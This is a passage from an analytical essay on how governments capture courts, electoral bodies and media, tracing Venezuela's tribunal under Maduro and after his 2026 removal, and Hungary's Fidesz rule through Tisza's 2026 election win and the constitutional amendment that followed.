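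The assembly swore in the three opposition deputies anyway on 6 January 2016. Five days later the Electoral Chamber held the whole assembly in contempt and declared void everything it passed while the three sat there. The usual penalty for disobeying the tribunal was a fine, and Salinas Rivera and Andreu-Guzmán found nothing in Venezuelan law that let judges cancel a parliament's work as a punishment. The assembly removed the three deputies on 13 January. The next day the Constitutional Chamber ruled that an assembly in contempt could not hold the president to account, but accepted that the assembly had now complied.

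The assembly complied but didn't regain its powers. It rejected Maduro's economic emergency decree, but the tribunal put the decree into force in February. In March the tribunal held that deputies could not undo the appointment of justices, which protected the December appointments from the only body with a reason to reverse them. In April it struck down an amnesty law for jailed opponents of the government.

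On 21 April the tribunal ruled on a lawsuit that opposition deputies had brought in 2011 against changes to the assembly's rules of procedure that weakened the minority. The tribunal had ignored the lawsuit for five years while the ruling party held the majority. Now it found the matter urgent, suspended some of the rules, and also required the assembly to reach agreement with the executive on any bill that affected the economy or the budget. The deputies tried to withdraw their lawsuit, but the tribunal refused to let them.

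On the same day, the tribunal ruled that a constitutional amendment could not shorten the term of a president already in office. The day before, the assembly had approved at first reading an amendment that would have cut the presidential term from six years to four. The tribunal said that anyone who wanted Maduro out early should use the recall vote. Six months later, the electoral council suspended the recall drive after lower courts in several states annulled signatures from its opening stage. The opposition could have replaced the heads of that council if it had kept its two-thirds majority.

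The tribunal's rulings became pettier over the summer. In June it found signs that the assembly had intruded on the president's powers by appealing to foreign governments and international organizations. In August it suspended the effects of sessions at which deputies had censured the food minister and given several bills a first reading. One of its objections was that the deputies had given 24 hours' notice of the sessions instead of the 48 it had required in April.

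By then the assembly had reseated the Amazonas deputies, arguing that the tribunal had spent more than six months on an objection that the law required it to decide in eleven days. The Electoral Chamber responded on 1 August with a new finding of contempt. The assembly removed the deputies again, but on 20 March 2017 the Constitutional Chamber ruled the removal invalid. It said that only the assembly's original leaders could remove the deputies, because the assembly had elected its current leaders while in contempt. The original leaders were no longer in office, since the assembly elects its leadership every January.

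A week later, on 27 and 28 March, the tribunal stripped deputies of their immunity from prosecution and claimed the assembly's legislative powers for itself or any body it chose. The second ruling arose from a dispute over oil. The government wanted to form new joint ventures with oil companies, and the law required the assembly's consent.

Even Luisa Ortega Díaz, the attorney general and until then a government ally, called this a break in the constitutional order. Within days the tribunal withdrew the most sweeping passages. Salinas Rivera and Andreu-Guzmán blame the security forces and armed civilians backing the government for more than 90 violent deaths at the protests between April and June.

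Maduro then called another constituent assembly without asking voters whether they wanted one. Chávez had asked them in 1999, but the tribunal ruled that Maduro didn't have to. The new assembly soon dismissed Ortega Díaz. It never wrote a constitution, but it assumed powers that let it replace the legislature, as la diaria's *Delcy Rodríguez dijo que “habrá elecciones” en Venezuela* (2026) reports.

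This is very direct evidence of self-reinforcement. Control of the tribunal prevented an elected majority from retaking the electoral council, and control of the council then helped stop the recall vote. An independent court might well have investigated the vote-buying claim, but it's hard to believe it would have left the case undecided for a year and a half while annulling most of what the parliament did. The rulings also show government allies using the tribunal to protect their earlier capture of it, as one would expect if early steps make later ones harder to undo.

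It is less clear how much the rulings mattered. They held because the army and police stood by President Maduro, who might have shut the assembly by force if the tribunal had ruled against him. That would have been riskier, because soldiers would have had to choose between an openly illegal order and a court. Some might have chosen the court, though nobody can say how many.

### The election of July 2024

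The government's allies had regained control of the assembly by the time it next renewed the tribunal. According to the International Commission of Jurists' *Venezuela*, 60 percent of the justices the assembly chose had already served on the tribunal, some for longer than the constitutional limit of twelve years.

The authorities barred María Corina Machado, the most popular opposition politician, from running for president in 2024. She chose a retired diplomat, Edmundo González Urrutia, to stand instead, as Fakti.bg's *Machado calls for elections in Venezuela in 2027* recounts. The electoral council declared Maduro the winner with about 52 percent to González's 43, but it has never published the results for individual polling stations.

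Venezuelan voting machines print a tally sheet when the polls close, and party witnesses are entitled to a copy. Opposition volunteers collected the sheets from more than four fifths of the machines and posted them online. The sheets showed González with about 67 percent of the vote and Maduro with about 30.

The missing sheets could not have changed the outcome. If the opposition's sheets cover 83 percent of the vote, a 37-point lead on them amounts to about 31 percent of all votes cast. Maduro would still have lost by about 14 points even if he had won every vote in the remaining 17 percent. The official result can be right only if the opposition forged many sheets, as the government claims. The council could have shown this by publishing its own sheets, but instead the tribunal certified Maduro's victory in August.

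Luo and Przeworski assume that an incumbent's advantage holds however much voters dislike him, which fits Venezuela in 2024 fairly well. Maduro stayed in office even though voters had turned against him by a huge margin and the voting machines, as far as anyone can tell, still counted correctly.

### Venezuela without Maduro

US forces bombed Caracas and captured Maduro early on 3 January 2026. The tribunal then ordered his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, to take over, and she became acting president two days later, according to Caracol Radio's *¿Qué se sabe de las elecciones presidenciales en Venezuela?* (2026). Rodríguez had presided over the 2017 constituent assembly, and her brother Jorge heads the National Assembly.

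Rodríguez has promised elections but won't name a date, and at the start of December 2026 Venezuela still had none for a presidential vote, as The Rio Times' *Venezuela Still Has No Election Date* (2026) reports. According to a US official, Washington wants Venezuela to have a new tribunal by the end of the year and a new electoral council shortly afterwards. Rodríguez would then declare the presidency vacant, which would open a six-month window for calling an election. Machado, who came back from abroad in October, wants the vote in 2027. The Rio Times' *Capriles Backs Machado, Faults Assembly* (2026) cites a news-agency report in which two of five sources thought an election unlikely before the end of 2027.

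The government held talks with a delegation from the assembly elected in 2015, which the old tribunal had overruled, and agreed to renew the tribunal. All 32 seats are open, but a ruling-party deputy chairs the committee that vets the candidates, according to The Rio Times' *Venezuela Drops 20% of Court Applicants* (2026), and the sitting assembly makes the final choice. Machado's movement isn't part of the talks, and she rejects the government's plan to hold regional elections first, according to MercoPress' *Soy la persona adecuada* (2026). She also says the government still holds more than 400 political prisoners.

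Because the US raid removed Maduro, nobody will know whether Venezuelans could eventually have done so themselves. He had survived losing control of parliament, mass protests and an election that he almost certainly lost. But insiders sometimes turned against the government, as Ortega Díaz did in 2017, and after 2024 it had few voters left. It might have fallen in 2027 or lasted another decade. The raid also means that Venezuela can't count as a case of domestic recovery, even if it holds a fair election next year.

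The aftermath of Maduro's removal shows more about how capture persists than about how a country recovers from it. Removing him did not free the tribunal, the assembly or the electoral council, and the people who ran them under him now have a large say in who replaces them. This continuity is partly due to the United States, which chose to work with Rodríguez and has an oil agreement with her government, so it is impossible to tell how long the captured institutions would have lasted without American support.

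### Was it the oil?

A rival explanation treats the sequence of captures as a minor factor. On this view, Chávez won because the old order had failed and stayed popular because oil money paid for social programmes, and Maduro had to rule by force when the money ran out. The economic record gives this view considerable support. GDP per worker fell by 32 percent in the twenty years before Chávez's first victory, according to Hsieh and colleagues. The price of Venezuelan oil then rose from around 10 dollars a barrel when he took office to around 100 in 2012. After 2013 the economy shrank by roughly three quarters in less than a decade.

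The constituent assembly replaced the Supreme Court in 1999, before the oil boom, so a windfall can't explain that step. Oil better explains the years from 2004 to 2012, when Chávez kept winning votes he might otherwise have lost, including the referendum on term limits. A government with that much money and popularity probably could have kept power for years even with independent courts.

It could not have done so after 2015, when the oil money was drying up and the voters had gone over to the opposition. At that point, a government without captured courts would normally have lost control of the electoral council and faced a recall. The collapse explains why Maduro needed the tribunal, and perhaps why he used it so crudely, but not why the tribunal was willing to help him, which resulted from the appointments of 2004 and 2010. The remaining oil money may also have bought the loyalty of the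 officers who enforced the rulings, in which case the two explanations can't be fully separated.

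## Hungary from 2010 to 2022: courts, media and election rules changed together

Maduro needed a captured court because he had lost control of parliament, but Orbán did not need one for most of his sixteen years in power. In April 2010, Fidesz and its small Christian Democratic ally won 53 percent of the vote, which gave them 263 of parliament's 386 seats, five more than they needed to amend the constitution. Amendments did not have to be confirmed by a referendum or a later parliament. The most useful evidence on whether capturing one institution helped them capture the next therefore comes from times when they lacked a two-thirds majority or held it by only a few seats.

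Fidesz won its large share of seats in 2010 under election rules that others had written. In 1994 the Socialists won 54 percent of the seats with 33 percent of the vote, and their coalition held 72 percent of the seats. To calm fears about its power, that coalition added a requirement that four fifths of parliament agree before anyone could redraft the whole constitution (Scheppele 2022, *How Viktor Orbán Wins*). But a two-thirds vote was enough to repeal the requirement, and Fidesz repealed it in July 2010. In April 2011 it passed a new constitution on a party-line vote after nine days of debate.

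### The Constitutional Court

Hungary has no second chamber and no federal states, and its president has little power, so the Constitutional Court was the main check on a parliamentary majority. Anyone could ask it to review a law, including people the law didn't affect. Kovács and Tóth (2011), in *Hungary's Constitutional Transformation*, follow the government's first year of changes to the court in detail. (Kovács worked there as an adviser at the time.)

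Fidesz first changed how judges were nominated. Until 2010 each party group in parliament had one seat on the nominating committee, so government and opposition had to agree on candidates. Fidesz redistributed the seats in proportion to each party's share of parliament. Electing a judge took a two-thirds vote in parliament, which Fidesz had, so it could now both nominate and elect judges alone.

In October 2010 the Constitutional Court unanimously struck down a 98 percent tax on public employees' severance pay, including payments already made. The tax hardly mattered for the budget, according to *Constitutional Court Curtailed*, an analysis by the Budapest research firm Political Capital. But the ruling suggested that the court might also block new surtaxes on businesses and a plan to divert private pension contributions to the state, both of which the government needed to meet its deficit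 targets.

Fidesz proposed to bar the Constitutional Court from reviewing laws on any subject that could not be put to a referendum. Academics and the court protested, so Fidesz narrowed the proposal to budget and tax laws. Parliament passed the restriction in November 2010 by 261 votes to 103, as JURIST's *Hungary Parliament restricts Constitutional Court's powers* (2010) reports. The court could still review these laws, but only against a short list of rights, such as human dignity and freedom of religion. Kovács and Tóth point out that the list left out property rights and the other grounds on which the court had usually struck down tax laws.

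The link between the ruling and the restriction is well documented. Government officials said openly that they had to limit the court because it might otherwise strike down their crisis taxes. But the court's resistance provoked the restriction, and the votes for it came from the election, so this does not show an earlier capture making a later one possible.

In 2011 Fidesz enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15, and it filled the new seats and later vacancies on its own. By 2016 the governing parties had nominated every judge, as Szente (2023), in *Court-Packing Accomplished*, reports. From January 2012 ordinary citizens could no longer challenge a law that didn't affect them. Besides the government and a few senior officials, only a quarter of the members of parliament could do so. In the parliament of 2010 that meant 97 members, or about four fifths of everyone outside the governing parties,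 so the left would have needed the far right's signatures. (Citizens did gain something in return, a right to challenge court judgments that violated their constitutional rights.)

The court kept resisting for a while. In 2012 and early 2013 it struck down penalties for homeless people living in public spaces and parts of a law that had stripped more than 300 religious groups of church status. In January 2013 it rejected a requirement that voters register before each election. A former minister in Orbán's first government was the main author of the ruling, and all the judges supported it except five recent Fidesz appointees, according to Mandiner's *Fidesz Yields to Constitutional Court and "Common Sense"* (2013). Fidesz gave up on registration for the 2014 election, as BBC News' *Hungary top court voids election law in blow to Orban* (2013) reports.

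That vote is about the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the Hungarian record. All the judges considered the same law, and those Fidesz had recently appointed voted to keep the registration rule while all the others voted to strike it down. With a few more such appointees, the rule would probably have survived.

In March 2013, before more vacancies allowed it to fully capture the court, Fidesz wrote most of the other provisions the court had rejected into the constitution and repealed all the court's rulings from before 2012. PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, called the re-enactment unacceptable.

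After that, the court seldom obstructed the government, though it still struck down the occasional rule. In July 2014, for example, it rejected a provision on compensating losing candidates in Budapest council elections, according to its own summary (Constitutional Court of Hungary, 2014). Szente argues that even a captured court has to rule against the government sometimes to look independent. That may be true, but it makes almost any single ruling consistent with his account. His case rests on the politically important rulings, nearly all of which favored the government.

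### Why the judges who had to retire did not come back

A 2011 law lowered the retirement age for judges, prosecutors and notaries from 70 to 62. It forced out 274 judges in 2012, almost a tenth of the total, and hit the heads of courts hardest because most of them were older. The European Commission (2013) gives the same number but includes prosecutors. The government said it wanted one retirement age for the whole public sector and a better balance of ages in the courts.

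The European Commission opened proceedings on 17 January 2012 but didn't sue until 7 June. Judges who had turned 62 before 2012 had to leave on 30 June, according to Courthouse News' *Judges Trump Hungary's Age Limits in High Court*. The Hungarian Constitutional Court annulled the retirement rule in July. On 6 November the Court of Justice of the European Union held that such an abrupt change was unjustified age discrimination. By then most of the judges had been out of office for more than four months.

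Neither ruling reinstated any judges. Szente notes that the Constitutional Court gave no instructions on reinstatement or compensation, and that the president and the National Office for the Judiciary, which were responsible for appointing judges, saw no need to act. The EU court can rule that a country has broken EU law but cannot appoint its judges. The legal ground, age discrimination, also narrowed the remedy, because compensating a judge does not restore a court's former president to office. The Commission closed the case in November 2013.

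The National Office for the Judiciary was new. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union (2012) reports that the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, found that no other European country ran its courts this way and that the reform as a whole threatened judges' independence. According to Szente, the heads of the office and of the supreme court repeatedly cancelled competitions for judicial posts that their preferred candidates hadn't won. The interference in appointments is documented, but it is an inference that the new judges went on to favour the government in their rulings.

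Fidesz applied its stated reasons inconsistently. In 2013 it lifted the age limit on the Constitutional Court so that five judges it favoured could stay, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026).

### Cardinal laws and nine-year terms

A cardinal law is one that parliament can pass or amend only with the votes of two thirds of the members present. Such laws go back to the negotiations that ended communist rule, when the parties agreed that a bare majority should not be able to change the electoral system or limit free speech. They work as a check as long as no party has a two-thirds majority, but a party that has one can entrench its own policies by writing them into cardinal laws. According to the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, the Venice Commission warned that the new constitution let the government cement its tax and social policy in this way.

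Long terms of office also entrench officials. Fidesz extended the chief prosecutor's term from six years to nine and raised the majority needed to elect one from half to two thirds. The old prosecutor stays until parliament elects a successor, so someone elected in 2010 would remain in office through the elections of 2014 and 2018, and after 2019 until two thirds agreed on a replacement. The chief prosecutor's office decides whether to bring charges, including against politicians.

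The Media Council oversees broadcasters, newspapers and news websites and can impose large fines on them. Parliament also elects its members by a two-thirds vote for nine-year terms, and the prime minister appoints its head for the same period. Constitutional Court judges serve twelve years, and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee notes that they may stay longer if parliament doesn't elect a successor.

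The government said that the changes would make the prosecution service more independent. Long terms often protect officials from the government of the day, but here a single party chose all the officials. In *Hungary's Illiberal Turn*, Bánkuti, Halmai and Scheppele (2012) warned that loyalists in long-term posts could veto the decisions of future governments. For instance, a Budget Council could stop parliament from adopting a budget. No successor with an ordinary majority has faced these arrangements, because Fidesz kept winning until April 2026, when it lost to a party that won two thirds of the seats.

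### The election law of 2011

The new constitution halved the size of parliament, which most people welcomed. Of the 199 seats, voters now fill 106 in single-member districts and 93 from national party lists. This required a new district map, which the government drew in private and put into a cardinal law. The smallest districts had about 60,000 voters and the largest about 90,000, and the large ones were mostly in areas that favoured the left. Scheppele cites a Political Capital study which found that if Fidesz and the left won equal numbers of votes, Fidesz would win ten more seats. Fidesz would also have won the 2006 election, which it lost, on the new map.

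Fidesz also abolished the second round of voting in districts. Previously, if no candidate won more than half the vote, the leading candidates met in a runoff, where supporters of the smaller opposition parties could unite behind one of them. Now the candidate with the most votes wins in a single round.

The 2011 election law's most unusual feature is winner compensation. Many countries that combine districts with party lists compensate losers by adding the votes for defeated district candidates to their party's list total, and Hungary had done this in part since 1989. The new law also adds the votes that a winning candidate didn't need for victory to the winning party's list total.

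Suppose party X beats party Y by 25,000 votes to 15,000 in each of ten districts, and every voter chooses the same party on the national list as in their district. X has 250,000 list votes and Y has 150,000. If the law compensates only losers, it adds Y's 150,000 district votes to its list total. Y then has 300,000 votes and wins about 55 percent of the list seats, which makes up for some of its district losses. X needed only 15,001 votes to win each district, so winner compensation adds the other 9,999 from each to its list total, raising it to 349,990. X then wins about 54 percent of the list seats as well as every district.

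Fidesz's results look like this in the figures given by Scheppele:

| Election | List vote | Seats | Districts won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 (old rules) | 53% | 68% | – |
| 2014 | 45% | 67% | 91% |
| 2018 | 49% | 67% | 86% |
| 2022 | 54% | 68% | 83% |

Fidesz lost eight points of its vote between 2010 and 2014 and kept almost the same share of seats, but the old system could favor the winner just as much. The gap between the winner's share of seats and its share of votes was 18 points in 1990, 21 in 1994 and 15 in 2010, compared with 22 in 2014, 18 in 2018 and 14 in 2022 under the new law. The size of this gap therefore doesn't show that the new law was more unfair. The bias in the electoral map and how close Fidesz came to losing its two-thirds majority are better evidence.

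Amending Hungary's constitution takes two thirds of parliament's 199 seats, or 133. Fidesz won exactly 133 in 2014 and in 2018, and 135 in 2022. Scheppele attributes six, five and six of those seats, respectively, to winner compensation. Without it, and assuming people had voted the same way, Fidesz would have won 127, 128 and 129 seats, still a comfortable majority each time but too few to amend the constitution alone.

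Votes from abroad also gained Fidesz a seat or two. Fidesz gave citizenship and the vote to ethnic Hungarians in neighbouring countries. They may vote by post, and between 94 and 96 percent of their votes went to Fidesz. Hungarians who keep a home address in Hungary but are abroad on election day are more likely to support the opposition, and they must vote in person at an embassy or consulate. The Constitutional Court upheld this difference in 2016, ruling that the right to vote doesn't cover how people cast their votes.

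In this case, a captured court ruled on the election law in the government's favour. Nobody knows how many emigrants would have voted by post, so it is uncertain how much the ruling helped. It may have mattered in 2018, when Fidesz would have lost its two-thirds majority if it had won one seat fewer.

### Newspapers, broadcasters and universities

In 2010 the government stopped placing state advertisements in critical media and threatened to end its contracts with companies that continued to advertise there. Newspapers were losing money worldwide, so foreigners did not easily notice that Hungary's were failing for a different reason. Orbán's friends bought many of the weakened outlets cheaply, and the government then resumed advertising in them.

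Relying on friendly media owners was risky because they could change sides. Lajos Simicska, who had been one of Orbán's most loyal business allies, broke with him after the 2014 election, and his outlets campaigned against Fidesz before the 2018 election. Fidesz won anyway, and Simicska gave up his companies to Orbán's supporters. Later that year, pro-government owners donated more than 500 outlets to the new Central European Press and Media Foundation (KESMA, from its Hungarian initials). Part of the appeal of a foundation was probably that no single owner could defect and take the newspapers with him.

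Mérték Media Monitor, a Hungarian watchdog, estimated in 2019 that outlets financed from sources controlled by the ruling party, Fidesz, had nearly 80 percent of revenue in the political news market. The figure includes the public broadcaster's state funding, so it probably overstates their audience share. In the 2022 campaign, the opposition's candidate for prime minister got five minutes on public television to present his programme, and Fidesz spent ten times as much on political advertising as the opposition.

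Control of the media plausibly won Fidesz votes, and so helped it win the majorities it used to remove more checks on its power, but nobody has measured how many votes. The united opposition was level with Fidesz in the polls for more than a year before the 2022 election, despite coverage that favored Fidesz. Russia then invaded Ukraine, and Orbán accused the opposition of wanting to drag Hungary into the war. He would have had more trouble convincing voters of this false claim if the opposition had been able to answer it on television.

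Foundations also took over most of the state universities, starting with Corvinus University of Budapest in 2019, with most of the transfers in 2021. The government chose the first members of the foundations' boards, including serving ministers, and the boards fill their own vacancies. Changing the arrangement requires a two-thirds vote in parliament, so the governing party's allies would keep control of the universities if it lost an election. The government said the change would make universities more flexible and less dependent on the state budget.

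Central European University was private, so the government used a different method, a 2017 law setting conditions that the university could hardly meet. The Constitutional Court delayed the case, first by setting up a working group to study it and then by saying it had to wait for the EU court. Szente finds that it had never delayed a case for either reason before. The university moved to Vienna, the EU court ruled against the law in 2020, and the Constitutional Court dropped the case in 2021. This is fairly direct evidence that capturing the Constitutional Court helped the government with a later step, although a two-thirds majority could have overridden an unfavourable ruling.

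### Fidesz's defence

Orbán admitted that the constitution was not a liberal one. *The rise and fall of constitutionalism in Hungary* (Halmai, 2018) quotes him as saying that more than 80 percent of the people had asked for a balance between individual freedom and the interests of the community. He seems to have been referring to a questionnaire that the government sent to every citizen. About 900,000 people returned it, according to unaudited figures. Hungary had roughly eight million voters, so 80 percent of the respondents would be about 9 percent of the electorate. Officials were still processing the answers when the draft constitution went to parliament.

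Supporters such as the legal scholar Béla Pokol argued that Hungary had moved to the British model, where the winner of an election governs without a powerful court that can block it. Halmai replies that Britain has other checks, and that Hungary kept a constitutional court but took away its power. Pokol's side has a point about the old court, which blocked parts of an austerity programme in 1995. Even Kovács and Tóth see a problem when judges who do not answer to voters often make budget policy.

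Fidesz's best defense is that it kept winning elections. In 2022 it beat a united opposition list by 20 points, and no plausible district map would have reversed that. Scheppele considers the elections rigged, but she writes that Orbán's handling of the war in Ukraine would have made him hard to beat even in a fair election. He had also given pensioners an extra month's payment and exempted people under 25 from income tax.

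Scheppele cites research by Isabel Mares and Lauren Young, who found that people in public-works jobs faced threats of dismissal in 2014 if they didn't vote for Fidesz. The public-works programme employed about 223,000 people by 2016. International observers judged the 2022 election unfair because the government dominated the media and state resources supported the Fidesz campaign. Even so, the results suggest that Fidesz was the most popular party throughout these years. They don't show that voters wanted it to be able to rewrite the constitution, least of all in 2014, when 55 percent voted for other parties.

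### When the two-thirds majority was missing

From 2015 to 2018 Fidesz lacked the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution. During that time it tried and failed to pass an amendment to keep out asylum seekers whom the EU wanted Hungary to accept. In 2010 the same government had amended the constitution ten times within half a year.

In December 2016, at the request of Hungary's commissioner for fundamental rights, the Constitutional Court gave itself the power to review EU law in order to protect the country's sovereignty and "constitutional identity", a concept new to Hungarian law. Fidesz wrote the concept into the constitution in 2018, after regaining its two-thirds majority. This is the best Hungarian evidence that a captured court helped the government do something it couldn't do alone, but it is only one case, and the court gave Fidesz less than the ban it had wanted.

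The failed amendment also shows how much the last few seats mattered, and the 2011 election law helped Fidesz win them. Fidesz had used its two-thirds majority to write the law, which then preserved that majority in 2018. Fidesz changed the law again in 2020. To run a national list, a party now needed candidates in 71 of the 106 districts, up from 27. Opposition parties could no longer keep separate lists without competing against each other in most of the country, so six of them, ranging from the left to the formerly far-right Jobbik, formed a single list. Most Jobbik voters then switched to Fidesz, by Scheppele's account, and the joint list received a million fewer votes than its members had won separately in 2018.

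In November 2021 parliament also let people register to vote in districts where they didn't live, and 157,551 did so for the 2022 election. Fidesz could have used this to have supporters register in close districts, but the election office counted these voters' ballots together with those of Hungarians living abroad, so nobody can tell whether the change affected any result.

Single-round districts and winner compensation, by contrast, reward whichever party finishes first, so they helped Fidesz only while it could expect to finish first.

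## Hungary in 2026: the government loses, and its successor rebuilds

On 12 April 2026 Fidesz lost a parliamentary election for the first time since 2006. The winner was Tisza, a centre-right party that had never stood for parliament. Its leader, Péter Magyar, is a lawyer who belonged to Fidesz until 2024. Orbán conceded that night and called the result "painful" (Sasipornkarn and Janjevic, 2026, *Hungary election*).

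Early reports gave Tisza between 136 and 138 seats because the National Election Office had not yet counted votes from embassies and from people voting away from home. Its full count gave Tisza 141 of the 199 seats, according to Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026). The split between district and list seats comes from XpatLoop's *All Votes Counted, Tisza Takes Supermajority in Hungary* (2026).

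| Party | List votes | Share | District seats | List seats | All seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tisza | 3,385,890 | 53.2% | 96 | 45 | 141 |
| Fidesz and its ally | 2,458,337 | 38.6% | 10 | 42 | 52 |
| Mi Hazánk (far right) | 358,372 | 5.6% | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Turnout was a record 79.56 percent, up from 70.2 percent in 2022, according to *Parliamentary Elections in Hungary* (2026) by KSH, the statistical office. The constitutional scholar Wojciech Sadurski points out in *Special Feature* (2026) that the votes and seats are almost the same as in 2022, with the parties' names swapped.

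### How Fidesz lost under its own rules

Fidesz still had most of the advantages it had built up since 2010. More than 80 percent of the traditional media supported it, according to a report by civil organizations that the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2026) published. It won 84 percent of the roughly 336,000 valid postal votes from abroad, according to figures in Diplomacy & Trade (2026). Just before the election, Political Capital's *From Dominance to Potential Uncertainty* (2026) cited estimates that vote buying and intimidation could affect up to a few hundred thousand votes, but Tisza won by about 928,000.

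Fidesz had much the same advantages in 2022, when it beat the united opposition by 20 points, so something that changed afterwards must explain its defeat. Political Capital's *The Desire for Change Swept Away the Orbán Regime* (2026) puts the economy first. Most voters' living standards had been falling since the autumn of 2022, inflation became the highest in the EU, and hospitals, schools and public transport deteriorated. Orbán had long relied on benefits for pensioners and the middle class, tax cuts, and subsidies for foreign carmakers. According to Eurac Research's *A revolution at the ballot box*, these became harder to pay for when growth stalled after the pandemic.

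The EU was also withholding about 18 billion euros because of corruption risks and breaches of the rule of law, as Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Peter Magyar neuer Ministerpräsident in Ungarn* reports. Fidesz couldn't capture the European Commission as it had captured most of the checks inside Hungary. The money would have eased the pressure on the budget, though it is hard to say how many votes it would have saved Fidesz.

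In 2024 it emerged that the president and the justice minister had pardoned a man convicted of covering up child sexual abuse at a children's home. The scandal was especially damaging for Fidesz, which presented itself as the defender of the family. Magyar broke with the party the same year. To Vima's *Hungary tests post-illiberal political shift* notes that he had been active in its circles for nearly two decades, so he knew the system and could criticize it with an insider's credibility. Simicska's defection had not been enough to defeat Fidesz in 2018, but he had no party, only newspapers and money.

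Magyar had a party that didn't need allies. The six-party list of 2022 had lost many of the voters of its member parties. OSW (2026), a research centre in Warsaw, observed before the 2026 election that the electoral system favours the winner most when the opposition is fragmented. Fidesz lost that advantage when it faced a single strong challenger.

Political Capital's figures imply that the joint list received a little under two million votes in 2022. Tisza received about 1.4 million more, while Fidesz lost about 600,000. On balance, more than half of Tisza's gain must have come from people who had voted for neither side in 2022, which fits the jump in turnout.

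Fidesz's control of television and newspapers didn't keep Tisza from reaching voters. The civil organizations found that Tisza's politicians reached two to three times as many people online as Fidesz's did. Political Capital thinks that campaign tours around the country also worked better than the government's media, and that investigative journalists hurt Fidesz by exposing its ties to Russia. It adds that Fidesz was in its own information bubble, so the defeat surprised even its leaders. If so, capturing the press had deprived the government of warnings about its unpopularity.

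One election can't show which of these causes mattered most, because the economy, the scandals and the challenger all changed between 2022 and 2026. The economy is probably why so many people wanted Orbán gone, and Tisza gave them a replacement they could agree on.

Once Tisza was clearly ahead, the electoral rules favoured it. It won 91 percent of the single-round districts, the same share as Fidesz in 2014. Winner compensation also gave it seats, but Political Capital found that Tisza would have comfortably won two thirds of the seats without it, according to Daily News Hungary. If the three parties had shared all 199 seats in proportion to their list votes, Tisza would have had about 109, a majority but far short of two thirds.

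### What a smaller majority could not have changed

Hungarians voted out a government that had captured the courts and most of the media, in an election held under rules it had written. The Centre for European Reform's *What Orbán's departure means for Hungary and for Europe* (2026) calls the result "previously inconceivable". The result shows that the claim that backsliding in Hungary had become irreversible is false.

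The weaker claim, that backsliding is self-reinforcing, still holds. Fidesz's early laws helped it win later majorities, and most of its advantages remained in 2026, but they were too small to make up for a deficit of almost 15 points. Fidesz had also tilted the conditions of the election without falsifying the count, so its defeat is weak evidence about countries such as Venezuela, where the electoral council declared the loser the winner.

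A government's election defeat doesn't by itself free the courts it captured. If Tisza had won 120 seats, Magyar would have become prime minister, but he could not have changed the cardinal laws, which covered about 35 subjects (Gizińska 2026, *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power*). If Fidesz's appointees on the Budget Council had blocked his budget past the end of March, the president, also chosen by Fidesz, could have dissolved parliament.

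Fortune's *Hungary voted for complete change in regime, Peter Magyar says* (2026) reports that many Hungarians had feared a simple majority would not be enough to change the system. A successor government can't normally expect to be able to rewrite the constitution alone, and Poland's new government in 2023 could not. Hungary therefore shows that voters can remove an entrenched government, but we learn much less from it about how an ordinary majority could undo what that government leaves behind.

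### The seventeenth amendment

Parliament elected Magyar prime minister on 9 May. His government let a long state of emergency lapse, restored Hungary's membership of the International Criminal Court and dropped charges against organizers of a Pride march. Human Rights Watch called these steps promising. On 15 June parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office. The limit counts years already served, so it bars Orbán from returning as prime minister (Washington Examiner, *Hungary changes constitution to ban Viktor Orban reelection*, 2026).

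On 22 June the government published a much larger change, a seventeenth amendment to the constitution, and gave the public five days to comment. Parliament passed it on 13 July. Among other things, the amendment ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom the Fidesz majority had elected in 2024.

Sulyok had tried to prevent this before the draft appeared. He asked the Constitutional Court whether an amendment could end an official's term early, and asked the Venice Commission a similar question. Fidesz had chosen the court's judges, so the case gave a captured court a chance to protect a loyal president. But on 19 June seven judges asked to withdraw because of a conflict of interest, and the court's president took the case off the agenda, as the legal scholar Nóra Chronowski recounts in *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (Verfassungsblog, 2026).

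The government had announced that it would begin proceedings to remove Sulyok if he refused to sign the amendment. He signed it and left office on 20 July. A captured court may be of little use to a party that has lost all its other power. Venezuela's tribunal could overrule a parliament because the president and the army supported the tribunal, while Hungary's judges faced a prime minister with enough votes to bypass them by rewriting the constitution.

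The amendment also restored an age limit of 70 for constitutional judges, which Fidesz had abolished. This ended the terms of four of the fifteen judges by 1 September, including the court's president, Péter Polt. Another provision limits members of parliament to 12 years. According to taz's *Verfassungsreform in Ungarn*, anyone who has reached that limit can't serve on the Constitutional Court either. That removed a fifth judge, Csaba Hende, Orbán's former defence minister, who had sat in parliament for about 20 years. On 27 July Tisza's majority replaced him with Pál Sonnevend, a university professor. Tisza had nominated Sonnevend only days earlier, and he received 138 votes, according to the Czech broadcaster ČT24.

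Some provisions restrain Magyar's own government. The Constitutional Court can again fully review tax and budget laws, a power Fidesz took from it in 2010, and its judges elect their own president. The country's president must now choose candidates to lead the supreme court and the National Office for the Judiciary from up to three people judges propose.

The term limit for members of parliament mainly hurts the opposition. It will keep 22 of Fidesz's 52 members from standing again but will take much longer to affect Tisza's. The amendment also cuts the number of subjects that require a two-thirds vote. This makes little difference to Tisza while it holds two thirds of the seats, but it will help any later government with fewer seats.

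In early July Magyar's government suspended the public broadcasters' news, which Heitzer (2026) describes in *Ungarn* as a pause for reflection. Public television had given Fidesz a large advantage, so the new government had good reason to reform it. But suspending the news also removed a possible source of criticism of the new government.

On 28 July parliament approved a National Asset Recovery and Protection Office, as Jucan (2026) reports in *Ungaria a înființat un birou care să recupereze fondurile delapidate*. Its task is to find and recover public assets that people acquired or used unlawfully. Businessmen who grew rich under Orbán can keep financing politics, and replacing judges and presidents does not address that kind of entrenchment. But if the government controlled the office's choice of targets, it could use the office against political opponents.

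Magyar first offered the presidency to the chess champion Judit Polgár, who declined. On 11 August parliament elected András Baka by 140 votes to 6, according to Știrile ProTV's *Andras Baka, critic al lui Viktor Orban, este noul președinte al Ungariei*. Fidesz boycotted the vote. Baka had headed the Supreme Court until Fidesz ended his term early, and the European Court of Human Rights later ruled that Hungary had dismissed him for criticizing the government. The presidency was open because Tisza had used a constitutional amendment to end his predecessor's term early too.

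### The argument over the removals

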